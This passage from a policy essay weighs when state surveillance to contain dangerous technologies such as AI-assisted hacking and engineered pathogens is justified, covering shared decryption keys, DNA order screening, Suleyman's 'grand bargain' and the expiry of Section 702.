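A court, a legislature and an independent auditor could each hold a share of the decryption key, so that the police could not decrypt a conversation on their own. Similar methods let a supplier compare a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences without showing the list to the customer or the order to the government. These tools protect innocent people well when the question is narrow and a machine can answer it accurately. They don't reduce false alarms, and they offer little protection if a president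 can replace enough of the keyholders.

### Between catastrophe and dystopia

Suleyman wants containment enforced strongly enough to prevent a catastrophe, "but not so invasively as to invite a dystopia". Bostrom's critics and defenders could all accept this aim, so it gives little guidance on how invasive containment should be. A workable rule is that a government should monitor the general public only if the expected harm is enormous, defences cannot arrive in time, narrower controls would fail and the monitoring would catch the attackers. On present evidence, AI-assisted hacking does not meet these conditions. An easily made pandemic pathogen might, but governments should first try controls on DNA and laboratories and strict security for any model that can design such a pathogen.

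Suleyman calls for "a new kind of grand bargain" between citizens and the state. Such a bargain is worth little to citizens who cannot take back a power their government abuses. American law set an expiry date for Section 702, but when the Senate declined to renew the power, the agencies could keep collecting under it for nine months.
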